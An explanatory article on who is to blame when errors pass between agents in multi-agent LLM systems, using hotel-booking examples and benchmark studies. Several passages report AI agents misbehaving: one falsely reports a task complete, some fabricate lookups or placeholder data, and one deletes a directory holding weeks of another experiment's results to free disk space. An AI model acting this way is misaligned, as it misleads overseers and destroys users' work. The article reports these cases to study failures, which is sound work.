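# Who is to blame when an error passes from one AI agent to another: the instruction or the recipient

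## What is a handoff, and what does it mean to blame someone for an error that passed through it?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and continues until it produces an answer or reaches a limit. A multi-agent system uses several of these programs for one request. Typically, a planner splits the request into parts, specialist agents carry out the parts with their own tools, and another agent reviews the result. Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, has five agents, including one that operates a web browser and one that navigates local files. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller software-repair teams of three agents, which diagnose, act and judge.

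These agents communicate by text. A handoff is a message in which one agent, the sender, gives another, the recipient, a task along with any accompanying information and constraints. A checker (many papers say "verifier") is an agent assigned to verify the work of others. When the outcome is wrong, the fault may lie in the message or in what the recipient did with it, and the final result can look the same either way.

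For example, a user asks for a hotel in Lyon for three nights, at no more than €450 in total. The planner instructs the booking agent to book three nights in Lyon for at most €450 for the whole stay. The booking agent finds a room at €140 a night, calculates a total of €420, and books it. The checker compares the booking with the user's request, confirms that the city and number of nights are right and that the total is under the limit, and approves it. The planner is the sender, the booking agent is the recipient, and nobody has made a mistake.

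How much the recipient depends on the message varies with the system's design. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a fairly strict arrangement in which a planner, called the orchestrator, passes programming work to a coding agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for the context. Each call opens a new conversation, although files in the workspace persist. The orchestrator has the exact field names that the finished program must accept and return, but its guidance on delegating calls only for clear descriptions and relevant context, not a verbatim copy. If the orchestrator paraphrases and drops a field name, the coding agent cannot recover it. An agent that does the whole job alone reads the contract file itself, so it can't lose information in a handoff. A booking agent set up like the coding agent would know only what the planner had written down about the user's wishes.

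The system also keeps a log of each run, called a trajectory, which records the run's steps in order. Each step is a message, an action or a tool result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write a trajectory as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where s is the state of the system and a is the action taken in that state. They assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Their dataset, Who&When, holds 184 annotated failures with logs of 5 to 130 steps. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, though systems differ in how much they record as one step.

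A log alone is not enough to establish who did what. In one software-repair run in *LongRCA Bench*, step 133 is logged under the computer terminal's name, but its text relays the acting agent's report that the work was complete, when a required configuration file was missing. The annotators held the acting agent responsible and kept step 133 as the point where the error entered.

### Error, propagation and failure

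In everyday speech, "the agent failed" can mean that it took a wrong step or that the job came out wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome. The distinction is useful because, in their sample of 1,794 runs by coding agents working alone in a terminal, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered.

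Researchers define a wrong step differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues require only that someone judge the action a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, use a stricter definition. They count a step as an error only if the agent committed to something rather than passively observing the environment, if the step was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and if it led away from every path that could still solve the task. The second condition matters for blame because it excludes decisions that look bad only in hindsight.

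An error leads to failure by propagating. A later step builds on the output of a wrong step, so it is either wrong too or correct work on a false basis. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that increase probably comes from hard stretches of a task, where errors would cluster anyway, but it is consistent with their other finding that mistakes inherited from earlier steps make up a growing share of all mistakes as a run goes on.

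In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the source of an error from the steps that merely carry it and from the symptom, which is the visible mismatch between the result and the task. The symptom can appear far from the source.

A travel-planning run in *LongRCA Bench* resembles the Lyon booking. The user wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returned lodging prices without saying whether they were per night or per stay. The accommodation agent recorded five candidates at steps 73 to 77 and treated every price as the total for two nights. One of them, at "$317 for 2 nights", was chosen. The planner allocated the money that seemed to be left to food and activities. The workflow's checker approved the budget and later rechecked the accommodation,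 still treating the price as a two-night total. During finalization, the manager agent corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget, from $357 to $257, but did not change the $317.

The final itinerary, at step 220, gives no lodging price. Prices in this benchmark are nightly rates, so the lodging cost $634. With $596 for flights, the total came to $1,230 before meals, according to the annotators' reconstruction. The benchmark's evaluator failed the run on commonsense grounds before reaching the budget test. The annotators put the error at step 73, almost 150 steps before the itinerary.

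Single agents show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs: the error that determined the outcome, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first observable sign of trouble. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In one run, an agent's command to change into a project directory failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program failed to save the work. Often no sign appears at all. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

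The decisive step may also look ordinary. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 runs and found that the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something, but reads made up 75% of all steps, so this mainly shows that decisive steps resemble other steps. Edits accounted for only 6%, yet judges looking for the decisive step chose an edit 31% of the time. They tended to blame the step where the wrong idea entered the code, although the agent had formed it earlier. These findings seem to conflict slightly with Rahman and colleagues' rule that a passive read is never an error. But the harm probably lay in the interpretation the agent adopted after reading, which their rule does count as an error.

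### The decisive error

If an error can travel this far, an investigator needs a rule for deciding which of many suspect steps to blame. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Most use the test that Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed in May 2025, or a similar one.

The test for a decisive error is counterfactual. Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run τ. The altered run τ′ replaces that action with a correct one, leaves every earlier step as it was, and lets the later steps adjust. If τ′ succeeds, so that Z(τ′) = 0, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If several pairs pass the test, Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest.

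The rule applies across agents in an example from Who&When, which *DeFA* (2026) uses as an illustration. A web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. An assistant compares two rankings in it at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count, which is wrong. Correcting either the comparison at step 16 or the output at step 19 would give the right answer. The rule selects the earlier step, and the benchmark's annotators did mark step 16. They evidently thought the retrieval at step 12 was sound.

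The rule picks the earliest step, and an instruction always comes before its execution. So when correcting either one would have saved the run, the rule assigns the blame to the sender.

The phrase "let the later steps adjust" can be read in two ways, and both cause problems unless one error caused the whole failure. The original wording has the later actions adjusted "to ensure correctness", and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) likewise lets the rest of the run unfold correctly. Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake in a run will always rescue it, provided the task can be done at all, even if that mistake was trivial or the agent repaired it two steps later. If the later agents instead react to the correction but otherwise make the same mistakes as before, then a program with two unrelated bugs, each enough to fail the test, contains no decisive error, because fixing one bug leaves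 the other in place.

In practice, people estimate what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems. Three experts did this for Who&When by reading the logs, and Liao and colleagues automate the same kind of estimate with a language model. The experts' written guidelines also differ from the formula. When several agents had erred, the experts were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, whereas the formula selects the one with the earliest. When no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. A Who&When label is therefore an informed opinion about where a correction would have worked.

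Some failures may have no decisive step. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* classed 30 of its 47 runs as "erosions" and 17 as "cliffs". Both studies looked at agents working alone, so the share in teams could be quite different. But a method that must always return one agent and one step will do so even when a failure has no decisive step.

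### What the blame is for

People ask who was at fault for at least three reasons, and the right answer can change with the reason.

Most of the research is about finding what to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues present attribution as an aid to debugging, and *DCFA* (2026) favours the decisive error because it is the most actionable point for a repair. Fairness matters little for this purpose, since a developer will happily change whichever part is easiest to change, regardless of which agent made the mistake. Nor does every verdict have to be right, because an overall tally is probably enough for deciding which component to work on next. The three automated methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried were poor at judging individual runs, but across all the Magentic-One logs, each method blamed the web browser agent most often, as the human annotators did.

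Developers also assign blame to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and the model shifts accordingly. As Rahman and colleagues point out, such a scorer is only as good as its ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Identifying one culprit per run is not enough for training, because the other agents' steps need scores too. What an agent could have known also matters, because penalising a recipient for a decision that was sound on the information it had trains it away from sound decisions.

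Another question is who must answer for the loss. An agent has no money to compensate anyone, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation, such as the firm that built the system, the business that ran it, or perhaps the user who approved the result. The step at which things went wrong is evidence, but what those parties promised each other and who could have prevented the harm may matter more. Tallies of errors across many cases don't help, because the person who lost money needs an answer about one case.

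In the Fort Lauderdale trip, the answer is different each time. The best repair may well be to make the search tool print "per night" beside every price, which would protect every later run whatever the agents do. For training, we would want to penalize the accommodation agent for recording a unit that the search result had not supplied, and probably the checker for approving it. A traveller who had paid for the trip and overspent would hold the company that sold the service responsible, regardless of which agent had misread a price.

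An agent can also cause a loss when there is no failure to attribute. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. Because the agent still built the project as requested, the benchmark scored the run as solved. Z(τ) was 0, and by the definition above the run contains no decisive error.

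## Is the fault in the instruction or in how it was carried out?

When a run fails and a handoff lies on the path to the failure, an investigator has to decide whether the error began with the sender or the recipient. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give rules for this decision in *LongRCA Bench*. They look for the root step, which is the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. A later step that only carries out, passes on or reveals an existing error is not a root.

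In a handoff, the instruction is the root if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out without correcting the error. The recipient has then acted on an inherited error. A step by the recipient can be the root only if it introduces the decisive error, either through a departure, which conflicts with what the instruction says, or through a new fault, which concerns something the instruction got right or never mentioned.

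An error that someone corrects before the run ends is no longer a candidate for blame, however bad it was. If the Lyon planner writes "two nights" but sends a correction before the booking agent books anything, the slip cannot be the root cause of any later failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in an automated method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. Their method assigns no responsibility to a deviation if a later step returns the system to a valid state. The correction has to fix the error in question, though. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, the manager agent corrected an arithmetic mistake in the food budget but left the misread room price unchanged.

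Sometimes no agent could have succeeded, because the task conflicts with the test that scores it. For example, the task may require a function that returns an empty list when the input is bad, while the test passes only if the function raises an error. An agent that follows the task will fail. Zhang, Feng and colleagues allow an input step, such as the one that states the task, to be the root of the failure only when the two requirements are explicitly incompatible and the investigator cites both texts from the log. An unclear request doesn't qualify. If a checker misses an error, the step that introduced the error is still the root, although the checker may deserve some blame too.

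### Three comparisons

To apply these rules, an investigator needs to compare the user's task, the sender's instruction and the recipient's execution with one another. Comparing the instruction with the task shows whether the sender made a mistake. Comparing the execution with the instruction shows whether the recipient did as it was told, and comparing the execution with the task shows whether what it did was right. All three comparisons are necessary because a recipient can follow a wrong instruction exactly, and one that disobeys a wrong instruction may be helping the user.

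The table gives the verdict for each combination under the rules above. The arrangement is this reference's own.

| Instruction against task | Execution against instruction | Execution against task | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Right | No error | Three nights at €140, €420 in all |
| Right | Follows | Wrong | New fault: the root is the recipient's step | Right room, wrong guest name (case C) |
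| Right | Departs | Wrong | Departure: the root is the recipient's step | Three nights at €160, €480 in all (case B) |
| Right | Departs | Right | Harmless departure: nothing to attribute | The planner suggests one booking site and the agent finds the room on another |
| Wrong | Follows | Wrong | Inherited error: the root is the instruction | The planner writes "two nights" and the agent books two (case A) |
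| Wrong | Departs | Right | Repair: the instruction's error drops out | The planner writes "two nights", but the agent reads the user's request and books three |
| Wrong | Departs | Wrong | The recipient's step, if its error has replaced the sender's; the instruction, if the sender's error survives | The planner writes "two nights" and the agent books four |
| Wrong | Follows | Right | Immaterial error: nothing to attribute | The planner writes "Lyons" and the site finds Lyon |

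A simple obedience check gives the wrong result when an agent repairs a bad instruction by departing from it. A developer who penalised every departure during training would teach the booking agent to book two nights, as instructed, for a user who had asked for three. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a pipeline of planner, executor and critic and used repair rates and harm rates to describe how models perform in each role. An agent with high repair and harm rates needs different treatment from one that rarely changes anything, even if both let the same number of errors through.

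When both agents have erred, the verdict depends on which error remains at the end. Suppose the planner mistakenly asks for two nights. If the booking agent books four, it has not carried out the planner's mistake, so the blame falls on the booking agent. If it books two nights but also exceeds the budget, the planner's mistake survives and comes first, so the label gives the planner's message as the root and omits the overspending. This loss of information is one reason some researchers prefer to divide the blame.

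The word "right" in the table's left-hand column is also hard to apply when an instruction leaves something out. Such an instruction may still be good if the recipient can find the missing detail or settle it sensibly, so whether the omission is a fault depends on what the recipient knew.

### Three failed bookings

The user in the Lyon example asked for three nights at no more than €450 in total. In case A, the planner writes "two nights" and keeps the price limit. The booking agent finds the room at €140 a night, books two nights for €280, and reports success. It followed the instruction exactly, but the instruction conflicts with the user's request, so the error originated in the planner's message.

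If obeying the planner counts as a mistake, the booking step also passes the counterfactual test, because the user would have been satisfied if the agent had booked three nights despite the instruction. The two steps would then tie, and the planner would take the blame because it acted first. *LongRCA Bench* avoids this tie by excluding steps that merely carry out an existing error. The planner is blamed either way, but under the benchmark's rule the booking agent did nothing wrong.

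In case B, the agent books a room at €160 a night, which comes to €480 for three nights, €30 over the limit. The planner's instruction is correct, so the root error can only be in the agent's step.

In case C, the agent books the right room for the right nights at €420, but it copies the guest's name incorrectly from the user's account, so the hotel has no reservation under the correct name. The planner never mentioned the name, so the agent has not disobeyed any instruction. A checker that compared the booking only with the planner's message would approve it. Finding the error requires comparing the booking with what the user needed.

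New faults come in several kinds, and the kind affects the remedy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sorted the origins of 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had enough information. In 25, an agent fabricated something, either by asserting what it had never observed, such as a lookup it had not performed, or by passing a placeholder to a tool as if it were real data. In 10, an agent misread or dropped an observation it had. The wrong name in case C would be a misreading if the agent had garbled the account details, and a fabrication if it had made up a name to fill an empty field. The counts are rough, because a language model did the sorting from a written protocol and no human checked its labels. The researchers also found the kinds the hardest part to define.

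An error can be both a departure and a new fault. Suppose the booking agent in case B sees "€160" on a listing that doesn't specify whether the price is per night or for the whole stay. The agent assumes it covers the whole stay and books the room, believing it has saved the user €290. The bill is still €480. The booking is a departure because it conflicts with the planner's limit. It is also a new fault because the agent was trying to respect the limit but misunderstood the price, and the planner had given no guidance on how to interpret prices.

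The recipient introduced the error in either case, but the step an investigator should mark depends on which case it was. If the agent worked out €480 and booked anyway, the error entered with the booking. If it misread the price, the error entered when it wrote down "€160 for three nights", perhaps several steps earlier. The two errors also need different repairs. A hard spending limit in the payment tool would stop an agent that ignores its budget. It would also stop one that misread the price, but only at the booking, after the agent had rejected other rooms because of a false comparison.

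### Cases from real runs

The software-repair run swe_bench_pro__071 in *LongRCA Bench* resembles case A, except that the planner's error is an omission. At step 27 of 162, the diagnosing agent told the acting agent to write a new parser for the output of repoquery, a command that lists software packages. The instruction omitted the task's requirement that the existing function parseInstalledPackages use the new parser for output with six fields. The annotators marked the handoff as the root cause.

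In both this run and case C, the sender didn't mention something, but the verdicts are opposite. The difference seems to be that the connection was part of the solution the diagnosing agent had agreed to specify, whereas a planner can reasonably expect a booking agent to copy a name correctly without being told. Judging this requires knowing how the two agents divide the work, as well as reading the message.

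The log of a Fort Lauderdale trip (travelplanner__021) contains a real example of the price misreading. The accommodation agent assumed the prices covered two nights and calculated that $287 of the budget remained after flights and lodging, when the trip was already $30 over. No earlier message had told the agent that the prices covered two nights, so the annotators held it responsible.

The misreading then passed back to the planner, which divided up the money that the accommodation agent had reported as left over. In that exchange, the planner was the recipient of another agent's error. An agent can be the sender in one exchange and the recipient in the next.

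The choice of step 73 as the root error in this run is questionable. That step records a property called Clean 1br at "$483 for 2 nights", which nobody booked. The property the agent eventually chose appears at step 74. Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the log doesn't establish a direct dependency between the two records, which the agent produced in a single output along with three others. Correcting step 73 alone might not have changed the wrong price at step 74 or the cost of the trip. The label makes sense if the whole output counts as one mistake that begins at step 73. If each step is judged separately, choosing the earliest error means blaming a step that didn't lead to the failure.

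Wang, Wu and colleagues open their paper with a case in which they leave the blame unsettled. At step 14, an orchestrator marked the constraints on a search, including a five-minute walk. At step 16, the WebSurfer, the agent that operates the browser, overlooked them, which led to the failure at step 19. The researchers attribute this to the WebSurfer's oversight in the caption to their illustration, but in the text they say it is unclear whether the fault was the orchestrator's "omission" or the WebSurfer's "negligence".

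Comparing the instruction with its execution should show where the fault lies. If the orchestrator included the five-minute walk in its message to the WebSurfer, the WebSurfer departed from a correct instruction, but if the orchestrator noted the constraint only for itself, the instruction was defective. An agent can "mark" a constraint in either sense, so an investigator has to look at the message the recipient received rather than at what the sender evidently knew.

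When the agents keep failing to make progress, the investigator has more evidence, because they can see how each side responds to failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues hold the planner responsible if it keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated signs that the command isn't working, and the executor responsible if it still produces bad results after the planner sensibly changes its approach.

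The paper gives an example of each kind of fault. In one run, the planner's instructions were at fault. The WebSurfer found that version 1 of the material it was looking for was out of date and returned a link to version 2. The planner had originally asked for version 2, but it kept telling the WebSurfer to search around version 1 until the WebSurfer gave a wrong answer based on that version. In the other run, the WebSurfer was at fault. The planner asked for a 24-hour place with self-service printing in a particular area, and the WebSurfer returned one that failed the self-service condition. The planner noticed and repeated the condition, but the WebSurfer returned another unsuitable result.

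The WebSurfer looks more at fault in the version 1 run than the verdict implies, since it had found the decisive evidence itself. A rule based only on the step where an error entered leaves out what the recipient could have said in reply.

How often the instruction is the root cause depends heavily on the system. In *LongRCA Bench*, a handoff was the root cause in 41 of 80 sampled runs with logged handoffs. All 80 came from teams in which one agent diagnoses a problem and tells another what to do, so much of the difficult thinking goes into the message. In the *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) benchmark, orchestrators and planners accounted for 18% to 29% of failures. Their mistakes were often in how they divided the task or which agent they chose, and might not show until much later.

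A cruder failure is common in CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a new team of agents for each task. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 59 failed CaptainAgent runs and found that 20% went wrong at the outset because the manager gave the team a garbled description of the task or a different task altogether. The agents then answered a question the user had not asked. These figures measure different things, since a planner can make mistakes outside its instructions, but none of them justifies generally presuming that the agent nearest the wrong result is to blame.

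### Separate labels for the role and the step

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues label each failed run with both a responsible role and a root step. The responsible role must appear somewhere in the log, but it can differ from the role the log records for the root step, so the step label alone doesn't identify who was responsible.

The run described earlier, swe_bench_pro__047, shows why the role and the step need separate labels. The computer terminal relayed the acting agent's false completion report at step 133. With a separate label for the role, the annotators could name the acting agent without blaming the terminal or moving the root away from the step where the false report entered the record. Their written explanation also separates the missing configuration file from the later checks that failed to detect it.

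The same confusion is easy with handoffs, because the log entry for a handoff names both the sender and the recipient. A bad instruction must be labeled as the sender's error, even though the recipient is the agent that will soon do the damage.

Separate labels also allow for half-right answers. An investigator of the misread €160 price might correctly name the booking agent but place the error at the payment, when the agent had misread the listing. A developer would then know which agent to work on, but might check the payment tool when the fault was in how the agent reads prices.

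Using two labels still assumes that someone in the log was at fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched all 184 Who&When logs for runs that ended because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. They found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels assign 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the web browser agent.

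Those labels may be correct, since an agent may well have misdirected the run before the crash. But neither the sender nor the recipient produced the answer that the benchmark scored, and a label that can only name an agent cannot record that. Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid some of this problem by excluding runs that infrastructure faults prevented from completing.

### How far back should the blame go?

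The main argument for blaming the origin of an error is that a repair there does the most good. *AgenTracer* (2025), which trains a model to trace failures, targets the earliest decisive error because a developer needs to separate the pivotal mistake from the many minor ones in a log. In case A, a developer could teach the booking agent to check the number of nights against the user's request. But if the planner had also sent "two nights" to an agent that books trains, the user would still get a ticket home a day early, whereas correcting the planner would fix both bookings.

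Evidence about recovery supports the same conclusion. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failures. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have followed the same bad plan again. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but never fully removed the original error. Their new plans typically changed the next action but were still based on the belief that had caused the problem.

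Even so, an error may not have to be repaired where it began. The same study estimated that an independent judge, which can act long after the mistake, could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs by reading the evidence that the working agents had ignored. The estimate for a fixed statement of the task, agreed at the start, was 67%. Both percentages are judgements made from the logs, and nobody reran the systems with either safeguard.

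The obvious objection to blaming the earliest step is that something usually came before it. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the steps they identified as the origins of errors with the steps that human annotators had marked as decisive in 88 Who&When runs. The two coincided in 40 runs. In 37, the researchers' origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agent at the marked step only acted on it. Even a one-step difference can cross a handoff and move the blame from one agent to another. In the remaining 11 runs, the researchers' origin came later, and in most of these the annotators had marked a real error that the agents later repaired.

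After moving from the booking agent to the planner, the search for the cause could go back further. The planner may have written "two nights" because the user had mentioned a weekend, and the user may have mentioned a weekend because the website's form suggested it. An investigator who always prefers the earlier explanation will end up blaming the user or the form.

Wang, Wu and colleagues have a test that supplies a stopping point. For a suspect step x, they collect the earlier steps whose defects could account for what went wrong at x:

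S(x) = { x′ ∈ Pre(x) : a defect in x′ explains the anomaly in x }

Pre(x) stands for the steps that lead into x. If S(x) is empty, x received valid inputs and produced a bad output, so the error began there. If S(x) contains anything, the investigator rules out x and looks at earlier steps. In case A, the planner's "two nights" explains the two-night booking, so the investigator rules out the booking agent. The planner's own input was a request for three nights, which doesn't explain "two nights", so the error began with the planner. A mention of a weekend would not change this if the request also gave the correct number of nights, because an earlier event can be blamed only if it was defective.

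This test cannot find a mistake in the user's own request, because every comparison so far has used that request as the standard. If the user typed "two nights" and meant three, then the planner, the booking agent and the checker all did their jobs, and nothing in the log conflicts. The rule on contradictory requirements provides one narrow exception, since it checks the request itself against the official test. In *LongRCA Bench*, the responsible role is "human" in 4 of 1,140 failures.

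Another way to stop the regress is to drop "earliest introduction" as the criterion. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, the annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* marked the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Wang, Wu and colleagues use the earliest decisive error in their formal definition, but they prompt the language model to prefer the step that first makes recovery difficult or impossible over the earliest deviation.

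In case A, the two criteria can lead to blaming different agents. The planner introduced the error, but anyone could still have corrected it until the booking agent paid for a room that the hotel would not refund or extend. A developer should look at the planner's message to reduce wrong instructions, and at the payment to find where a last check would have saved the trip.

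## What if the instruction was vague, incomplete or changed on the way?

Case D is harder than cases A, B and C, where it was clear what the planner should have told the booking agent. The user again asks for three nights in Lyon at no more than €450 in total. The planner writes "Book a hotel in Lyon for three nights" and leaves out the price limit. The booking agent finds a room at €200 a night, books it for €600, and reports success.

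In Case D, the booking agent did what the message asked, and the result is wrong because the message was incomplete, so the error looks inherited from the planner. But the planner never mentioned price, so the agent's choice of an expensive room also counts as a new fault. Both definitions fit because the planner may have dropped a constraint or may have left the price to the agent's judgement.

### Whose job was it to mention the price?

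The planner had read the user's request, which the booking agent may not have seen. A message without a price limit looks the same whether the planner forgot the limit or the user never set one, so the agent had no clear sign that anything was missing. The planner could easily have prevented the overspending by including the limit in its message.

The case against the booking agent is that it lacked ordinary competence. Most travellers care what a room costs, and a hotel may refuse to refund €600. The agent could have asked the planner for a budget before paying, or picked a room with free cancellation so that a wrong guess would have cost little. No planner can write down every preference, so an agent that fills each gap with the first option it finds will cause losses whoever instructs it.

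*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an invented case of this kind. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference, and the chatbot passes the job to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office. The proposed remedy is a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. When the booking agent finds the departure airport and cabin class fields blank, it stops and asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor.

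A form makes an omission visible, which strengthens the recipient's duty to ask. In case D, an empty field for the maximum price would have left the booking agent with little excuse for not asking. But a form covers only the details its designer thought of. An empty price field could also mean the user has no limit, so the planner would need a way to enter "no limit".

A recipient also shouldn't ask about every missing detail. The planner's message didn't mention breakfast, the floor or the type of bed either, and an agent that asked about all of these would save little work. The safe default isn't always obvious either, since the cheapest bed in Lyon may be in a dormitory near the airport.

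The verdict in case D therefore depends on how the system shares the user's original request. If the system attaches the request to every handoff, the booking agent had the €450 limit, the planner did not need to repeat it, and the €600 booking is the agent's own error. If the agent starts each job in a new conversation, as the coding agent in *AppSci-Bench* does, it knew only what the planner wrote, and the planner's omission is the root error. The case is harder to judge if the request was in a shared log that the agent could open but was not told to read. The absence of any budget in a booking task seems a good enough reason to check the log.

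Blame also depends on the agent's role. If the planner had already chosen the hotel and room, and the agent only had to fill in the payment page, it would have had little reason to question the price. An agent that both finds and books the room is responsible for choosing between a cheap room and an expensive one. If its standing instructions also tell it to confirm a budget before paying, the planner's omission doesn't excuse the agent.

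Leaving out a constraint isn't always a mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that hold private information and work for different principals (the people or organisations they serve). One act can be faithful to one principal and a failure towards another. If the booking agent belonged to the hotel, the planner would have good reason to hide that its user would pay up to €450. The planner would then have to check the offer before agreeing to pay, and the error in case D would be its failure to check.

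The cost of asking can be set against the cost of guessing with a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question, including the delay. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose one in five users whose planner gives no budget would object to a €600 bill, and each of them loses €150. The expected loss from guessing is then €30, which easily justifies sending the planner a message. For a guess about breakfast, the expected loss might be only €1, and waking the user at night to ask would be worse than that. Free cancellation brings the loss from a wrong guess close to zero, so an agent that chooses a refundable room has less need to ask.

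Suppose a booking agent chooses the room, sees only the planner's message and can easily reach the planner. I would place the root cause in the planner's message because it left out the limit, though the booking agent should still have asked the planner.

### Can agents learn when to ask?

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, trained a small model to decide when a handoff needs a question. They first had annotators label the messages between agents in 824 logs. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They found four kinds of error:

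- Signal corruption (36.8%): a message passes on a wrong fact, a wrong unit or a malformed result.
- Data gap (29.1%): a message leaves out something the recipient needs, as in case D.
- Referential drift (27.3%): two agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing.
- Capability gap (6.8%): a task goes to an agent that isn't suited to it.

The trained model, or clarifier, reads each message before the recipient acts on it. It decides whether to ask a question, which of the two agents to ask, and what to say. Formally, it aims to maximise the run's expected usefulness, E[U], while keeping the expected cost of its questions, E[C], within a budget B. The clarifier first learns by copying a stronger model's decisions on logged handoffs. Reinforcement learning then gives it +1 for a question that settles the matter, −1 for one that makes another question necessary,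 and 0 for staying silent. It also loses points for asking repeatedly and gains them when the final answer is correct.

Lin and colleagues added the clarifier to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. With GPT-5 as the clarifier, it rose by 4.40 to 4.69 points. However, in the three systems with detailed cost figures, runs with GPT-5 took 21% to 40% longer and cost 18% to 44% more. The small clarifier increased the cost by 3% to 10%. According to the paper's abstract, the added delay was also below 10%, but in the detailed results it ranges from 3% to 19%.

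Rewarding only correct answers worked poorly. On one programming benchmark, accuracy was 79.0% without a clarifier, 83.6% with the full set of rewards, and 79.7% when only the final answer was rewarded. That version was also the slowest and most expensive, probably because nothing discouraged needless questions.

A single question settled 82.5% of the data gaps the clarifier asked about, compared with 58.3% of the cases of referential drift, in which two agents understand a word differently. A missing fact is easy to supply when asked, but with referential drift each agent may answer the question using its own meaning of the word.

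These results partly support a duty to ask, since questions added little overhead and usually helped. They don't show that the booking agent in case D would have known to ask. The clarifier can notice that a limit has disappeared because it sees the user's query or the current subgoal alongside the message, but the booking agent would have only the message. The experiments also used short problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model, as the working agent, and none involved waiting for a person to reply.

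### Four ways to lose a price limit

The €600 bill in case D came from an omission, but an ambiguous instruction could have led to the same bill. Suppose the planner writes "three nights, at most €450", and the agent takes €450 as the limit for each night. The planner could have added "in total", and the agent, if it noticed both readings, could have asked which was right. If one reading is much more natural, whoever departed from it bears more of the blame. Neither reading is much more natural here, so the planner's wording is the earlier fault.

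Or suppose the planner writes "the user would like to stay around €450 if possible". The planner has kept the topic and the figure but turned a limit into a preference. With this weakened constraint, an agent that finds nothing suitable at €450 can book at €600 without disobeying its instructions.

Finally, the planner may write "at most €450 for the whole stay", and the agent may book the €600 room anyway. The planner stated the limit and the agent ignored it, so the booking is a departure from the instruction, as in case B.

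Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, warn that failures with different causes can look alike from outside. When an agent acts without a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. They developed it with six expert annotators, using runs of seven multi-agent systems. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 among human annotators and 0.77 between the experts and a language model that applied the same labels.

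| MAST label | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

The shares for all 14 labels add up to 100%, so failure to ask made up 6.8% of labelled failures, which doesn't mean it occurred in 6.8% of failed runs. The first label also covers more than bad instructions. It applies to any breach of the task's stated requirements, even by an agent that received them in full.

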